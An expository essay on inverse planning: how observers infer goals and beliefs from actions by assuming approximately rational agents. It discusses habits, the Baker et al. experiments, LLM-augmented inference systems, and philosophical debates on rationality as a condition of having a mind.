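# Inverse planning, the assumption of rational agents, and people who act by habit

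## What inverse planning is, and what counts as a habit

Inverse planning is a theory of how an observer works out what someone wants and believes by watching what they do. The observer assumes that the person chooses actions roughly as a sensible planner would, then reasons backwards to the goals and beliefs that would have led such a planner to act that way. Cognitive scientists use the theory to explain everyday social judgement, and computer scientists use closely related methods to build machines that infer what people want. Both groups face the difficulty that people do a good deal out of habit, and a habitual action need not follow from anything the person currently wants or believes.

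Suppose Maya's firm moved last month. At the junction near her home, the old office is to the left and the new one is to the right. This morning she turns left. An observer who treats the turn as part of a plan will look for a reason, such as a box she wants to collect from the old office or an email about the move that she missed. Habit would explain the turn without any such reason, since Maya has turned left here every working morning for six years and was thinking about something else. Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018), in *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, use almost exactly this mistake to illustrate a "slip of action", a response that the surroundings trigger regardless of the person's goal.

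The three explanations lead to different predictions about what Maya does next. If she wants the box, she will drive to the old office and go in, taking another route if roadworks block the left-hand road. If she missed the email, a colleague who rings about the move will be telling her something she didn't know. If she slipped, she will probably notice halfway and turn round without learning anything new, and if roadworks had blocked the left-hand road, she would have driven to the new office.

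### The parts of a plan

Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to others theory of mind, a term that *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* (Van-Horenbeke and Peer, 2021) traces to the psychologists Premack and Woodruff. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) defines it more narrowly as a causal model of how perceptions, beliefs and desires combine to produce actions and feelings. The narrower definition is useful because people can predict behaviour without such a model. In the paper's example, an office worker named Harold always heads for the spot where he last saw his favourite food truck. A colleague could use that rule to predict where he will go without considering his beliefs. The rule fails only when something new happens, such as Harold arriving to find a gorilla, or his grandmother. Similarly, someone who has seen Maya turn left two hundred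 times can predict the next left turn without inverse planning, which would add a possible explanation of why she makes it.

To make that view exact, modellers use terms from the mathematics of decision-making. A *state* describes everything in the situation that is relevant to the choice; for Maya, this includes where her car and her firm are. An *action* is something she can do in that state, here turning left or right. Her *reward function* assigns numbers to what she wants, such as 10 for reaching the place where her colleagues are, 0 for reaching an empty building, and minus 1 for every five minutes on the road. Her *beliefs* are the probabilities she gives to things she cannot see, such as a 99% chance that the firm has moved. A *planner* is the process that uses the reward function and the beliefs to work out what to do. Its output is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of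 each action in each state. At this junction, the policy might give a probability of 0.95 to turning right and 0.05 to turning left. Left gets some probability because most models assume that the planner sometimes errs, with better actions more likely than worse ones.

A policy only describes behaviour, so something other than a planner could have produced it. For example, turning left at a particular junction nineteen times in twenty is a policy, but a driver could have formed that habit over six years of commuting and might have done no planning this morning.

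### Running the planner backwards

The backwards step uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. In words: the probability of a goal, once the observer has seen the action, is proportional to how likely someone with that goal would be to act that way, multiplied by how likely the goal was beforehand. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write it like this:

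P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The vertical bar means "given" and the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the likelihood, which the planner computes. The second is the prior, which is how probable the observer thought each goal was before seeing anything. To turn the products into probabilities, the observer divides each one by their sum over all the goals under consideration.

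Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Maya has business at the old office and a 90% chance that she is heading for the new one, and that a planner bound for the old office turns left with probability 0.95, while one bound for the new office does so by mistake with probability 0.05. Multiplying each goal's initial probability by the probability of a left turn under that goal gives 0.095 and 0.045. Dividing 0.095 by their sum gives about 0.68, so a single left turn raises the probability that Maya has business at the old office from 10% to about 68%. To predict her next move, the observer runs the planner forwards again under each goal and averages the results, weighting each goal by its new probability. If at the following junction a driver bound for the old office carries straight on with probability 0.95, and a driver bound for the new one with probability 0.05,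 the observer predicts a 66% chance that Maya will carry straight on.

Inferring a goal is harder when the observer is also unsure what the person believes. Maya might turn left because she wants her box and knows about the move, or because she wants to start work and hasn't heard about it. The observer can't tell which from the turn alone, and has to rely on the prior or wait for more evidence. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum avoided this problem by assuming that the person can see the whole environment, which leaves only the goal to infer. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) dropped that assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. Their model, which they named Bayesian theory of mind, infers beliefs, desires and perceptions together from how a person moves through a space.

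In every version, the likelihood comes from a planner. The calculation above didn't include the driver's six years of left turns. In it, a driver heading to the new office could turn left only by random error, with a probability of 5%.

Inverse planning has roots in psychology and computer science. In 1944 the psychologists Heider and Simmel found that adults see simple moving shapes as agents with purposes. Philosophers and infant researchers later gave informal accounts of the reasoning that might lie behind such impressions. Computer scientists wanted programs to recognise goals, a task Van-Horenbeke and Peer describe as taking a sequence of actions and returning the goal that best explains it. Many early programs relied on stored knowledge of how people carry out particular tasks, or on large records of past behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell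 set out in 2000, instead recovers a reward function from behaviour by assuming that the agent chose well. Baker and colleagues brought the psychology and the computing together in 2009. They noted that earlier models had used rationality assumptions, but that nobody had checked those models against the judgements of human observers.

### Goal-directed action, habit, routine and script

Goal-directed control means choosing an action for its expected outcome. *Hierarchical Action Control* defines this in a way experimenters can test. An action is goal-directed if the person changes it both when it stops causing the outcome and when the outcome loses its value. If Maya's left turn towards the old office is goal-directed, she would stop turning left if the council made that road a dead end, so that it no longer led to the office. She would also stop if the road stayed open but the firm moved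 out, so that the office was no longer worth reaching.

A habit is a learned tendency to repeat an action in a familiar context, largely regardless of the outcome's current value. Researchers disagree about what the brain stores. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, describe an association between a context and a response that builds gradually as someone repeats a rewarded action in a stable setting. Ho and colleagues describe an association between an action and past reward, and add that a habit contains no representation of what will happen next. On either account, an observer may see the action continue after the reason for it has gone.

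Habits can still be sensible and serve what people want. Wood and colleagues distinguish actions that depend on a goal from actions that are merely consistent with one. Someone who reaches for a seat belt out of habit ends up safer, but need not have thought about safety, even unconsciously. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, add that habits tend towards rewarding behaviour as long as the environment doesn't change, and that they take very little thought. For six years Maya's left turn took her where she wanted to go. A planner would have turned left on those mornings too, so an observer could not have told whether she was planning or acting by habit.

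Some psychologists reject the distinction. Kruglanski and Szumowska, for example, hold that goals drive all human action. Wood and colleagues discuss one of their examples, in which a professor walks up to the door he has used for years, although he knows that builders have closed it. Kruglanski and Szumowska say that a leftover goal of using the old door was stronger than his goal of using the new one. Wood and colleagues say that the familiar walk across campus triggered the response directly, and that he began acting on his goals when he met the barrier. They object to the rival account mainly because it can't be refuted. Whenever an experiment rules out one goal, a defender can propose another. That objection seems fair, and it applies to inverse planning as well, because an observer who can propose goals without limit can interpret any behavior as a plan. The professor's walk doesn't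 settle the dispute by itself, since both accounts can explain why he changed course at the closed door.

A routine is a sequence of actions that someone regularly performs in the same order, such as showering, having coffee and driving to work. It can serve a goal throughout and still contain habits. *New perspectives on repetitive behaviour* gives the example of John, who runs laps at a set time each day and grabs a towel from the same place each time. The laps are his routine, and reaching for the towel is a habit. Some questionnaire evidence supports this distinction. In *Creature of Habit*, people's answers about their everyday tendencies fell into two scales, one for routines and one for automatic responses, which correlated only weakly. (The same work counts both as forms of habit, so the field does not use the words consistently.) In *Impulsivity and compulsivity are differentially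 associated with automaticity and routine*, more impulsive people reported more automatic responses but fewer routines. The paper's interpretation is that routines keep some tie to a goal, which automatic responses lack. Both findings rely on self-reports, which may be inaccurate for things people do without thinking.

A script is tied to a situation more than to a person. Schank, in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, defined a script as "a predetermined sequence of actions that define a situation". In a restaurant, the customer enters, sits, reads the menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves, and the waitress, chef and cashier have their own parts. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, tested whether people share such sequences by asking Stanford undergraduates to list what people generally do on various occasions. The 33 students who described a restaurant meal mentioned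 730 actions in total, and only four were mentioned by just one student each. This agreement is striking, though the students were a rather uniform group.

A habit can belong to one person, as Maya's left turn does, whereas a script is shared. A tourist in a café can follow the local script without any habit, by paying full attention and copying the people at the next table. Schank used the term "script" more loosely. He illustrated it with a bear that gets its honey the same way it has many times before, and contrasted this bear with one new to the woods, which has to make a plan. On the definitions given here, the first bear has a habit or a routine rather than a script, because other bears need not do the same.

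### How people act, and how observers think they act

How Maya chooses is a different question from how an onlooker thinks she chooses. The literature often conflates the two, partly because the same mathematics is used for both. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, help to distinguish them. A forward model predicts what people will do from their beliefs and goals. An inverse model infers beliefs and goals from actions, and it needs a forward model to do so. Onlookers may rely on a forward model that doesn't describe how people really choose. Ho and Griffiths state outright that the assumption of human rationality is false, but they also report that inverse models built on it have correctly predicted how adults, children and even infants reason about other people's goals and costs.

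Gershman and colleagues recruited 264 adults online to watch a figure on a map take the same route either two or eight times. When a shortcut then opened, 94% of those who had seen two trips predicted that the figure would take it, as did 86% of those who had seen eight. The researchers compare this with a study of people finding their own way through a virtual maze, in which most participants, after nine repetitions, overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available. The comparison is loose, since looking down on a map is not much like walking through a maze. Taken at face value, though, it suggests that a rational planner is a fairly good model of how people expect others to navigate, but a poor model of how they navigate themselves.

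Which question matters depends on what the model is for. A psychologist who wants to explain an onlooker's judgement should build the onlooker's mistakes into the model. If most people would wrongly conclude that Maya wants something at the old office, a good model of them should predict that conclusion. An engineer building a car that infers Maya's destination should avoid the same mistake, because the car would take her to the wrong building. But an engineer who wants passers-by to understand what a robot is about to do needs to know how people interpret movement, including where they get it wrong.

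## How goals and beliefs are inferred from actions

The calculation for Maya's left turn used 0.95 and 0.05 as the planner's probabilities without deriving them. A working model has to compute such probabilities for every combination of goal, location and available move. Most models do this with the same short formula, which contains most of their assumptions about rationality.

### From a goal to the probability of an action

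The observer starts with a list of candidate explanations. In the simplest case, each candidate is a goal, such as reaching a particular café. If the walker might also be mistaken about something, each candidate pairs a goal with a belief. For example, she might want to reach the first café and think it is open, or want to reach it and think it is shut. Each candidate gets a prior probability, and the priors add up to 1. The observer cannot infer an explanation that is missing from the list, however well it would fit the actions.

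Next, the planner calculates the value of each action for someone with that goal. This value, Q(s, a, g), is how good it is to take action a in state s when the goal is g, and then to act as well as possible afterwards. In their 2009 maze experiments, Baker and colleagues made the cost of a move proportional to its length, so a step to the next square cost 1 and a diagonal step about 1.4. Standing still also cost 1, and the costs stopped once the agent reached its goal. Q is then minus the length of the shortest route that begins with that action. Computer scientists call a problem specified this way, by its states, actions, effects and costs, a Markov decision problem.

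The values then have to become probabilities. The usual formula is the softmax:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′, g))

Here exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. The sum on the bottom runs over all available actions a′, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For that reason, modellers often write only that P(a | s, g) is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a, g)). Only the differences between the actions' values affect the probabilities. When β is 1, an action that saves two steps is about 7.4 times as likely as the alternative, and when β is 2 it is about 55 times as likely. Modellers call an agent who chooses this way softmax-rational or Boltzmann-rational.

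The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At zero, every action is equally likely whatever the goal, so the observer's priors don't change. As β grows, the agent almost always takes the best action, and a single step in the wrong direction nearly rules a goal out. If two actions are equally good, the agent is equally likely to take either, however large β is. β also depends on the units of cost, because doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling β. Modellers usually choose the value that best fits the judgements of human observers. A fitted β therefore describes how reliable observers think the agent is, which may differ from how reliable it actually is.

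The last stage combines the steps. The observer multiplies together the probabilities of all the actions seen so far, each computed for the place where the agent stood at the time, and then multiplies by the prior:

P(g | all steps) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × P(a₂ | s₂, g) × … × P(a_T | s_T, g)

Dividing each product by the sum over all candidates gives the posterior, the probability of each goal in the light of the whole path.

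### A walker and two cafés

A walker on a grid of streets is heading for one of two cafés. Alba's is four blocks due north of her, and Bruno's is three blocks north and three blocks east. To keep the arithmetic short, she can go only north or east at each corner. Each block she walks lowers her utility by 1. The observer initially thinks the two cafés are equally likely destinations and sets β to 1.

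If she is going to Alba's, the walk is four blocks if she starts north, so Q is −4. Starting east adds two blocks, one out of her way and one back, so Q is −6. The softmax turns those values into probabilities of 0.88 for north and 0.12 for east. If she is going to Bruno's, the walk is six blocks whichever way she starts, so each direction has a probability of 0.5. The difference in value between the two directions stays the same at the next two corners, so these probabilities apply to all three steps.

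She goes north. Multiplying the priors by the probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for Alba's and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for Bruno's, which makes Alba's 64% likely. She goes north again, and Alba's rises to 76%. Then she turns east, which has a probability of only 0.12 if she is bound for Alba's and 0.5 if she is bound for Bruno's, so Alba's drops to 43%. The one step east outweighed the two steps north because someone bound for Alba's had little reason to turn east, whereas someone bound for Bruno's could easily have begun by going north.

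With a different β, the observer would have interpreted the same walk differently. The table gives the probability that she is heading for Alba's.

| β | After north | After north, north | After north, north, east |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 61% | 54% |
| 1 | 64% | 76% | 43% |
| 3 | 67% | 80% | 2% |

With β at 0.25, the observer expects her to wander a lot, so attributes the turn partly to chance and still slightly favours Alba's. With β at 3, the turn makes the observer almost certain where she is going.

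Beliefs can change the conclusion. Suppose that from the second corner the walker can see a notice on Alba's door saying that it is closed today. Someone who prefers Alba's would head north until she read the notice, then head for Bruno's like anyone else going there. The turn east now has a probability of 0.5 whichever café she prefers, so it is not evidence of her preference, and the probability that she prefers Alba's stays at 76%. The model therefore has to include what she could see and what she believed at each corner, as well as where she walked.

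### What "approximately rational" assumes

Modellers usually describe the agent in these calculations as approximately rational. The softmax that represents this combines several assumptions, and habitual behaviour violates most of them.

In the formula, actions depend only on the present situation and on what the agent currently wants and believes. The past matters only if it has changed one of those things, so the calculation for Maya left out her six years of left turns. A modeller could add those years to the description of her situation, but a planner would ignore them because they don't change the length of any route or the value of arriving.

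A model that uses Q, the value of everything that follows from an action, also treats the agent as having weighed the consequences of each action. A person acting from habit has not done this, but the model will still predict her actions correctly as long as nothing changes.

The softmax allows for mistakes, but only random ones, where one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. If Maya is going to the new office and turns left by mistake with a probability of 0.05, the probability that she does so on two given mornings is 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. But if habit caused the slip on Monday, the same junction can trigger another on Tuesday, and the probability of that second slip is much higher than 0.05. Her habitual slips also all lead towards the old route, whereas a softmax agent spreads its errors over all the inferior options, choosing worse ones less often.

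The softmax also makes worse mistakes rarer. With β at 1, the walker makes a detour of two extra blocks 12% of the time, but one of four extra blocks only 2% of the time. How much a mistake would matter today does not directly affect the strength of a habit, though it may have an indirect effect, since someone with a train to catch is probably more attentive to where she is going.

Finally, the observer knows the planner. To compute Q, the observer needs the agent's costs, the layout of the streets, the effect of each action and a value for β. Baker and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had told their participants how the agents weighed distance or chose their moves. They thought it plausible that people bring such assumptions with them, and called for direct tests. A habit breaks this assumption whenever the observer runs a planner for someone who isn't planning. (Some researchers keep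 a planner but limit its computing power.)

These assumptions describe what observers expect, not necessarily how people behave. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker (2012) called the resulting inference "explanation by rationalization", meaning that the observer attributes whatever mental states make the action look most sensible. An observer infers the box in Maya's old office in roughly this way.

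### The maze experiments

Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgements follow this calculation and, if so, what kinds of goal people consider. They compared three versions of the model, which give different explanations for why a woman walking down a street might stop, turn and run the other way. In the fixed-goal model, she has one destination throughout, so the turn can only be noise. The changing-goal model adds a small probability at each step that she has switched to a new goal, so she may have changed her mind. In the subgoal model, she may have had something to do on the way to her destination, such as posting a letter. They also tested a simple heuristic, with no planning over the whole path, in which the goal is probably whatever the agent has just moved towards.

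In the first experiment, 16 people from MIT's pool of volunteers watched short animations of a dot moving around a grid of 17 by 9 squares. The researchers told them that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places, and that it couldn't pass through walls. A wall in the middle of the grid was solid in some animations and had a gap in others. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal.

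A second group of 16 saw longer versions of the same paths and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third experiment, 23 people watched one alien make up to four trips to the same place and then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The researchers fitted each model's parameters to some of the animations and tested its predictions on the rest. The table shows the correlation between those predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

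| Judgement | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Latest movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal at the end of the path so far | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Goal at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Route from a new starting point | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment the heuristic did almost as well as the best planning model, but all four models make similar predictions for most of the paths, because an alien that walks straight towards something is probably going there. The cases that best separate the heuristic from the planning models have a gap in the wall. Suppose an alien goes around the wall when a gap would have given it a shorter route to goal B. Once past the wall, it takes a step that would suit A or B equally well. The heuristic gives the two goals about equal probability. People rated A nearly twice as likely, as the planning models predict,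 apparently because an alien bound for B would have used the gap. The evidence that people take account of routes not taken is clear in these animations, but it comes largely from this small set.

The fixed-goal model could explain detours only by assuming that the alien acted unreliably, and it fitted best with β at 0.5. The changing-goal model could also explain a change of direction as a change of goal, and it fitted best with β at 2. This matters for habits because an observer with too few kinds of explanation will treat any action they can't explain as noise.

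In the second experiment, the fixed-goal and subgoal models did badly because people's answers varied from point to point along the path. These models infer a single final goal for the whole path, so their predictions were the same at every point. People also seemed to treat the aliens as less rational than before, since the best-fitting value of β for the changing-goal model fell from 2 to 0.5. The researchers suggest that the task was harder, or that a new sentence in the instructions influenced participants by telling them that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go.

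The third experiment comes closest to the problem of habit because the observer sees the same individual more than once. When the alien's paths all detoured through the same spot, participants expected it to pass through that spot again, even from a new starting point that required a detour. Their confidence grew with the number of trips and the size of the detour. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route, so it could not account for these expectations. The subgoal model treated each repeated detour as further evidence that the alien wanted to visit the spot, and its predictions closely matched people's ratings.

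The researchers give the example of a commuter who regularly goes a few blocks out of their way at the same place and time of day. They write that this suggests an intentional stop, for example to buy groceries. But a commuter who once shopped there and still takes the old route out of habit would make the same detour. The researchers consider it stronger evidence when a person passes through the same place from several different starting points. This seems right, since a habit tied to one familiar route is less likely to appear on an unfamiliar one. Their aliens did start from different positions, but none of the models included habit as an option, and nobody asked the participants whether they had considered it.

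The researchers also calculated which kind of goal best explained all the paths in each experiment. In all three experiments, that kind of goal also best matched people's judgements. This suggests that observers choose a type of explanation to suit the behaviour, as well as a particular goal within that type. The researchers were already extending the idea to cases in which the observer must decide whether a moving thing is an intentional agent, an animate being moving without intention, or an inanimate object. The same calculation could in principle compare planning and habit as explanations of a person's actions.

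### Food trucks and mistaken beliefs

Baker and colleagues tested their 2017 model, which infers beliefs as well as desires, with a story about a hungry student. Three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, visit a campus that has only two parking spots. The student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, where he can see the Lebanese truck in the far spot. Then he turns back and goes to the Korean truck. Observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find that truck behind the building. They infer his desire for something that isn't in the scene by the same reasoning that applied to the closed notice on Alba's door.

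The model adds two stages before the planning. The student first perceives whatever is in his line of sight, then uses Bayes' rule to revise his beliefs about which truck is where. After that, he chooses a move through a softmax over expected values, with a small penalty for each step. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, because the agent sees only part of the state it is in. The observer considers many combinations of preferences and initial beliefs, treats them as roughly equally likely beforehand, and works out which of them fit the path.

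Sixteen participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the far spot. The researchers varied the position of the building, the starting point, the trucks present and the path, which gave 78 scenarios. They excluded five from the analysis because the paths were not consistent with a rational agent. In a second experiment, 176 people recruited online saw only the path that someone took in search of food and had to work out where three food carts were.

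The researchers compared the full model with three others. One assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, and another that walking took him no effort. The third left out mental states and predicted the ratings from his movement towards or away from each place.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
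| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing the effort of walking from the model made its judgements about beliefs worse, as well as its judgements about desires. If walking takes no effort, an observer can learn little from a trip around the building about what the student hoped to find there. The inferences therefore depend on one another, which is the researchers' main argument for modelling them together.

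On beliefs, the movement cues matched the full model almost exactly in predicting people's answers. But their weights were fitted separately to each experiment (10 weights in the first and 48 in the second), and most of their predictions fell into two clumps, so they missed much of the variation in people's answers. On desires, the full model captured the broad differences between seven types of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck or looking behind the building and coming back. Within a type, its finer predictions bore almost no relation to people's ratings, which varied little.

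### Rewards and costs

In both of these studies every step cost every agent the same. People differ in what they find hard as well as in what they want, and observers can use that. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues named this idea the naive utility calculus in 2016. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, describe it as the everyday assumption that other people maximise the rewards they expect and minimise the costs. The quantity that the agent tries to make as large as possible is then

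utility = reward − cost

and the observer tries to infer both terms on the right.

Suppose Alba's is now two blocks away and Bruno's is six, and the walker goes to Bruno's. If each block she walks lowers her utility by 1, a fully rational walker must value Bruno's at least 4 more than Alba's. But if the street to Alba's is a steep hill and each block of it lowers her utility by 3, both walks lower it by 6 and she may prefer Bruno's only slightly. An observer can't tell from this one choice whether she strongly prefers Bruno's or dislikes hills, but can tell from further choices, such as whether she also avoids the hill when it leads to the post office.

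In Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' best-known test of this kind, an astronaut crosses alien terrain to reach a space station and may collect care packages on the way. Participants see the route and judge how tiring each type of ground is and how much the astronaut wants each package. Ying, Truong and colleagues used the published judgements from 47 of these scenes in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025), and note that models built by hand for the task had already reproduced those judgements well.

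The calculus gives the observer more to infer, but it still assumes that the person plans. If someone takes a longer route, the observer must infer that they want something along it or dislike something on the shorter one, and still can't explain the choice by habit.

### Agents without a past

The aliens, students and astronauts in these experiments had no history. In the first two maze experiments, each animation was supposed to show a different alien. In the third, participants saw at most four trips before the researchers introduced a new alien and told them to set aside what they knew about the last one. Baker and colleagues gave the student in the food-truck scenarios a new name and colour each time so that participants would not carry anything over. The goals were also few and clearly marked. These controls are sensible for an experiment on inference, but they gave no agent a chance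 to form a habit or, just as importantly, to look as if it had one.

The high correlations therefore show that inverse planning predicts what people conclude about a stranger in a new place. They do not show how people judge a colleague on her usual commute. They also do not show that the conclusions are correct, because the dots on the screen had no real desires. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may plan well when moving through space to reach food or similar rewards, which would make inferences about such movement accurate. They also suggest that observers may extend the same reasoning to situations where people do not plan well. Commuting falls somewhere between the two, because it is movement through space, but people have repeated it hundreds of times.

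### Language models in the calculation

Until recently, researchers had to build each of these models by hand, listing the goals, describing the streets or the campus, and programming the costs. This is manageable for a maze but not for a kitchen. Several systems published in 2025 give part of the work to large language models, the type of program behind chatbots, but still use Bayes' rule for the inference. They differ in which part they give to the language model, and therefore in how they handle the assumption of rationality.

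Ying and colleagues use a language model to specify the planner's world. Their system, LIRAS, converts the pictures and the instructions that human participants received into a formal description of the objects, rules and possible actions, along with a list of beliefs, goals or costs that the agent might have. A conventional program then runs inverse planning on that description. LIRAS still assumes that the agent is rational, meaning that it keeps its beliefs consistent with what it sees and chooses actions by the softmax. The researchers say they wanted to preserve this assumption.

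In the food-truck task, LIRAS's inferences correlated with people's judgements at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. The language model it was built on, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached only 0.01 and 0.23 when it answered the questions directly. The improvement came from the Bayesian calculation, since the correlations were still only 0.03 and 0.19 when the same model wrote the formal description but estimated the answers itself. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, reached 0.52 and 0.45 on its own, and it did slightly better than LIRAS on the astronaut's costs. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so LIRAS's advantage over a language model working alone may be smaller now.

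The written rules can also change the inference. In one set of mazes, a player collects keys to open doors and reach a gem. If each blue key opens only one door, a player who fetches a distant blue key seems to be after gem B, because the keys for the other gems were nearer. If a blue key opens any number of blue doors, the same key would also let the player reach gem A. Under this second rule, both LIRAS and human participants judged A and B about equally likely, while the language models working alone still favored B.

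AutoToM, which Zhining Zhang and colleagues presented in the same year, goes further by automating the choice of model as well as the inverse planning. It works from text, so Ying and colleagues tried it on their pictures by first having a language model describe each scene. Inaccurate descriptions made the later reasoning unreliable, so the result reflects the quality of the descriptions more than that of AutoToM.

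LAIP, a system developed by Gelpí and colleagues, has no separate planner. A language model generates hypotheses about what a person likes, simulates the situation from that person's perspective, and estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. The system then applies Bayes' rule using ordinary arithmetic. The researchers tested it on a version of the food-truck problem in which someone walks away from a Chinese restaurant until a Japanese one comes into view, sees that it is closed, and returns to the Chinese one. LAIP assigned a probability of 48% to the best-fitting hypothesis, that the person prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. The same language model, GPT-4o, assigned it 1% when asked for the probabilities directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, LAIP assigned the hypothesis less than 1%.

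LAIP loosens the assumption of rationality without dropping it. The ideal observer that the researchers used as a benchmark assumes that the person takes the most efficient path to a favourite restaurant, apart from a 1% chance of a random move. The language model isn't restricted to this assumption, and its 20 hypotheses included one that the person chooses at random and another that she isn't fussy and takes whatever is convenient. It could also generate the hypothesis that she always eats in the same place on Tuesdays. The results don't show whether it would give such a hypothesis sensible probabilities, because the task gave the person no history.

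A third approach uses the language model as the policy, so the model gives the probability of each action directly. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) train a small language model on 1,000 simulated videos of household activity, labelled with the person's goals, beliefs and actions. They then use it to correct a much larger model that contains more knowledge about the world. If training has doubled the probability that the small model gives to an action, the system also doubles the large model's probability for that action, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To compare two explanations of what someone is doing, the system takes the ratio of their probabilities at each step and adds the logarithms of these ratios, which is equivalent to the multiplication in the café example.

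Their test was MMToM-QA, a set of 600 questions about videos in which a person searches a flat for objects. The system answered 81.3% correctly, and people answered 93.0% correctly. (LAIP scored 67.5%, but only on the questions about goals and using text, so the two systems' scores are not comparable.) The system does not apply a softmax to computed costs, and its definition of an agent does not require efficiency. However, the probability of each action still depends on a goal and a belief, and the small model learned from simulated behaviour that was organised around goals. The researchers also trained it to prefer successful actions to failed ones. Part of the rationality assumption has therefore moved from an equation into the training data, where it is harder to inspect. If the simulated residents never went to a cupboard out of habit after the cups had been moved, the system has had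 no examples from which to learn that real people do this.

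## Why observers are thought to assume rationality

An observer who uses inverse planning assumes that an agent is roughly rational before seeing it do anything. Two claims could justify this assumption. The strong claim is that nothing could have beliefs and desires unless it behaved largely rationally. The weak claim is that the assumption is right often enough to be a useful first guess. Someone can accept the weak claim and reject the strong one.

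Maya's left turn towards an office she knows is empty raises a different problem for each claim. If minds must be rational, it is unclear how the turn could be something she did rather than something that happened to her. If rationality is only a default, the turn is a case where the default is wrong, and the problem is how common such cases are and whether an observer can recognise them. Philosophers have argued mainly for the strong claim, while research on infants and the mathematics of inference bear mostly on the weak one.

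### Rationality as a condition of having a mind

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. To predict a chess computer's next move, someone could use its circuits and the laws of physics (the physical stance) or what its makers designed it to do (the design stance). Or they could ignore how it works, treat it as wanting to win and knowing the rules, and expect a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and it is the only practical one against a strong program. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he explained how to apply it to people. The observer works out what a person ought to believe, given what they have had the chance to learn, and what they ought to want, then expects them to do whatever best serves those wants. Baker and colleagues describe inverse planning as running this principle in reverse.

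Dennett also held that to have beliefs and desires is to be reliably predictable in this way, so his view is a version of the strong claim.

Donald Davidson reached a similar conclusion by thinking about translation. Suppose a traveller notices that a stranger says the same phrase whenever it starts to rain. She can conclude that it means "it's raining" only if the stranger generally notices the weather and says what he believes. If he could believe anything, she couldn't tell what the phrase meant. Davidson's principle of charity is therefore that an interpreter should assume a speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent. He thought this assumption was necessary, because an interpreter who found mostly error and confusion would have no grounds for saying that the stranger had beliefs. Actions raise the same difficulty, because what people do depends on both their beliefs and their desires.

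Stephen Stich objected in 1981 that people attribute beliefs to irrational agents all the time. In his example, a boy sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents instead of 13. The customer easily understands that the boy has made a mistake, thinks he has given the right change, and will be embarrassed when he finds out. Stich thought people understand others by their resemblance to themselves, mistakes included, and do not need to compare them with an ideal.

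Dennett replied that it is hard to say exactly what the boy believes. He might believe that 25 minus 12 is 11, that the coins in his hand come to 13 cents, or that the lemonade costs 14. Perhaps none of these fits everything else he would say and do. In that case we have to explain the slip from the design stance, as a fault in how he does arithmetic. This seems right about the slip itself, but Stich's point still counts against an ideal standard, since the customer understands the boy well enough without supposing that he gets his sums right. Maya's turn is similar. There may be no good answer to which belief produced it, and an observer who followed Dennett's advice would use the design stance and cite six years of commuting.

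An ideally rational agent never holds inconsistent beliefs. One way to check for inconsistency is to go through every combination of true and false, but the number of combinations doubles with each new belief. Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that could check one combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it ran for the whole age of the universe, it could check only 138 beliefs.

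*Minimal Rationality* (1986) proposes the weaker condition that someone with given beliefs and desires must draw some of the appropriate inferences and take some of the appropriate actions. One of its examples is a man who knows that a flame can ignite petrol and does not want to die, but holds a lighted match near a tank to see whether it is empty. The man has the belief in memory but fails to bring it to mind. Maya is much like him, since if asked she would say at once that her firm has moved.

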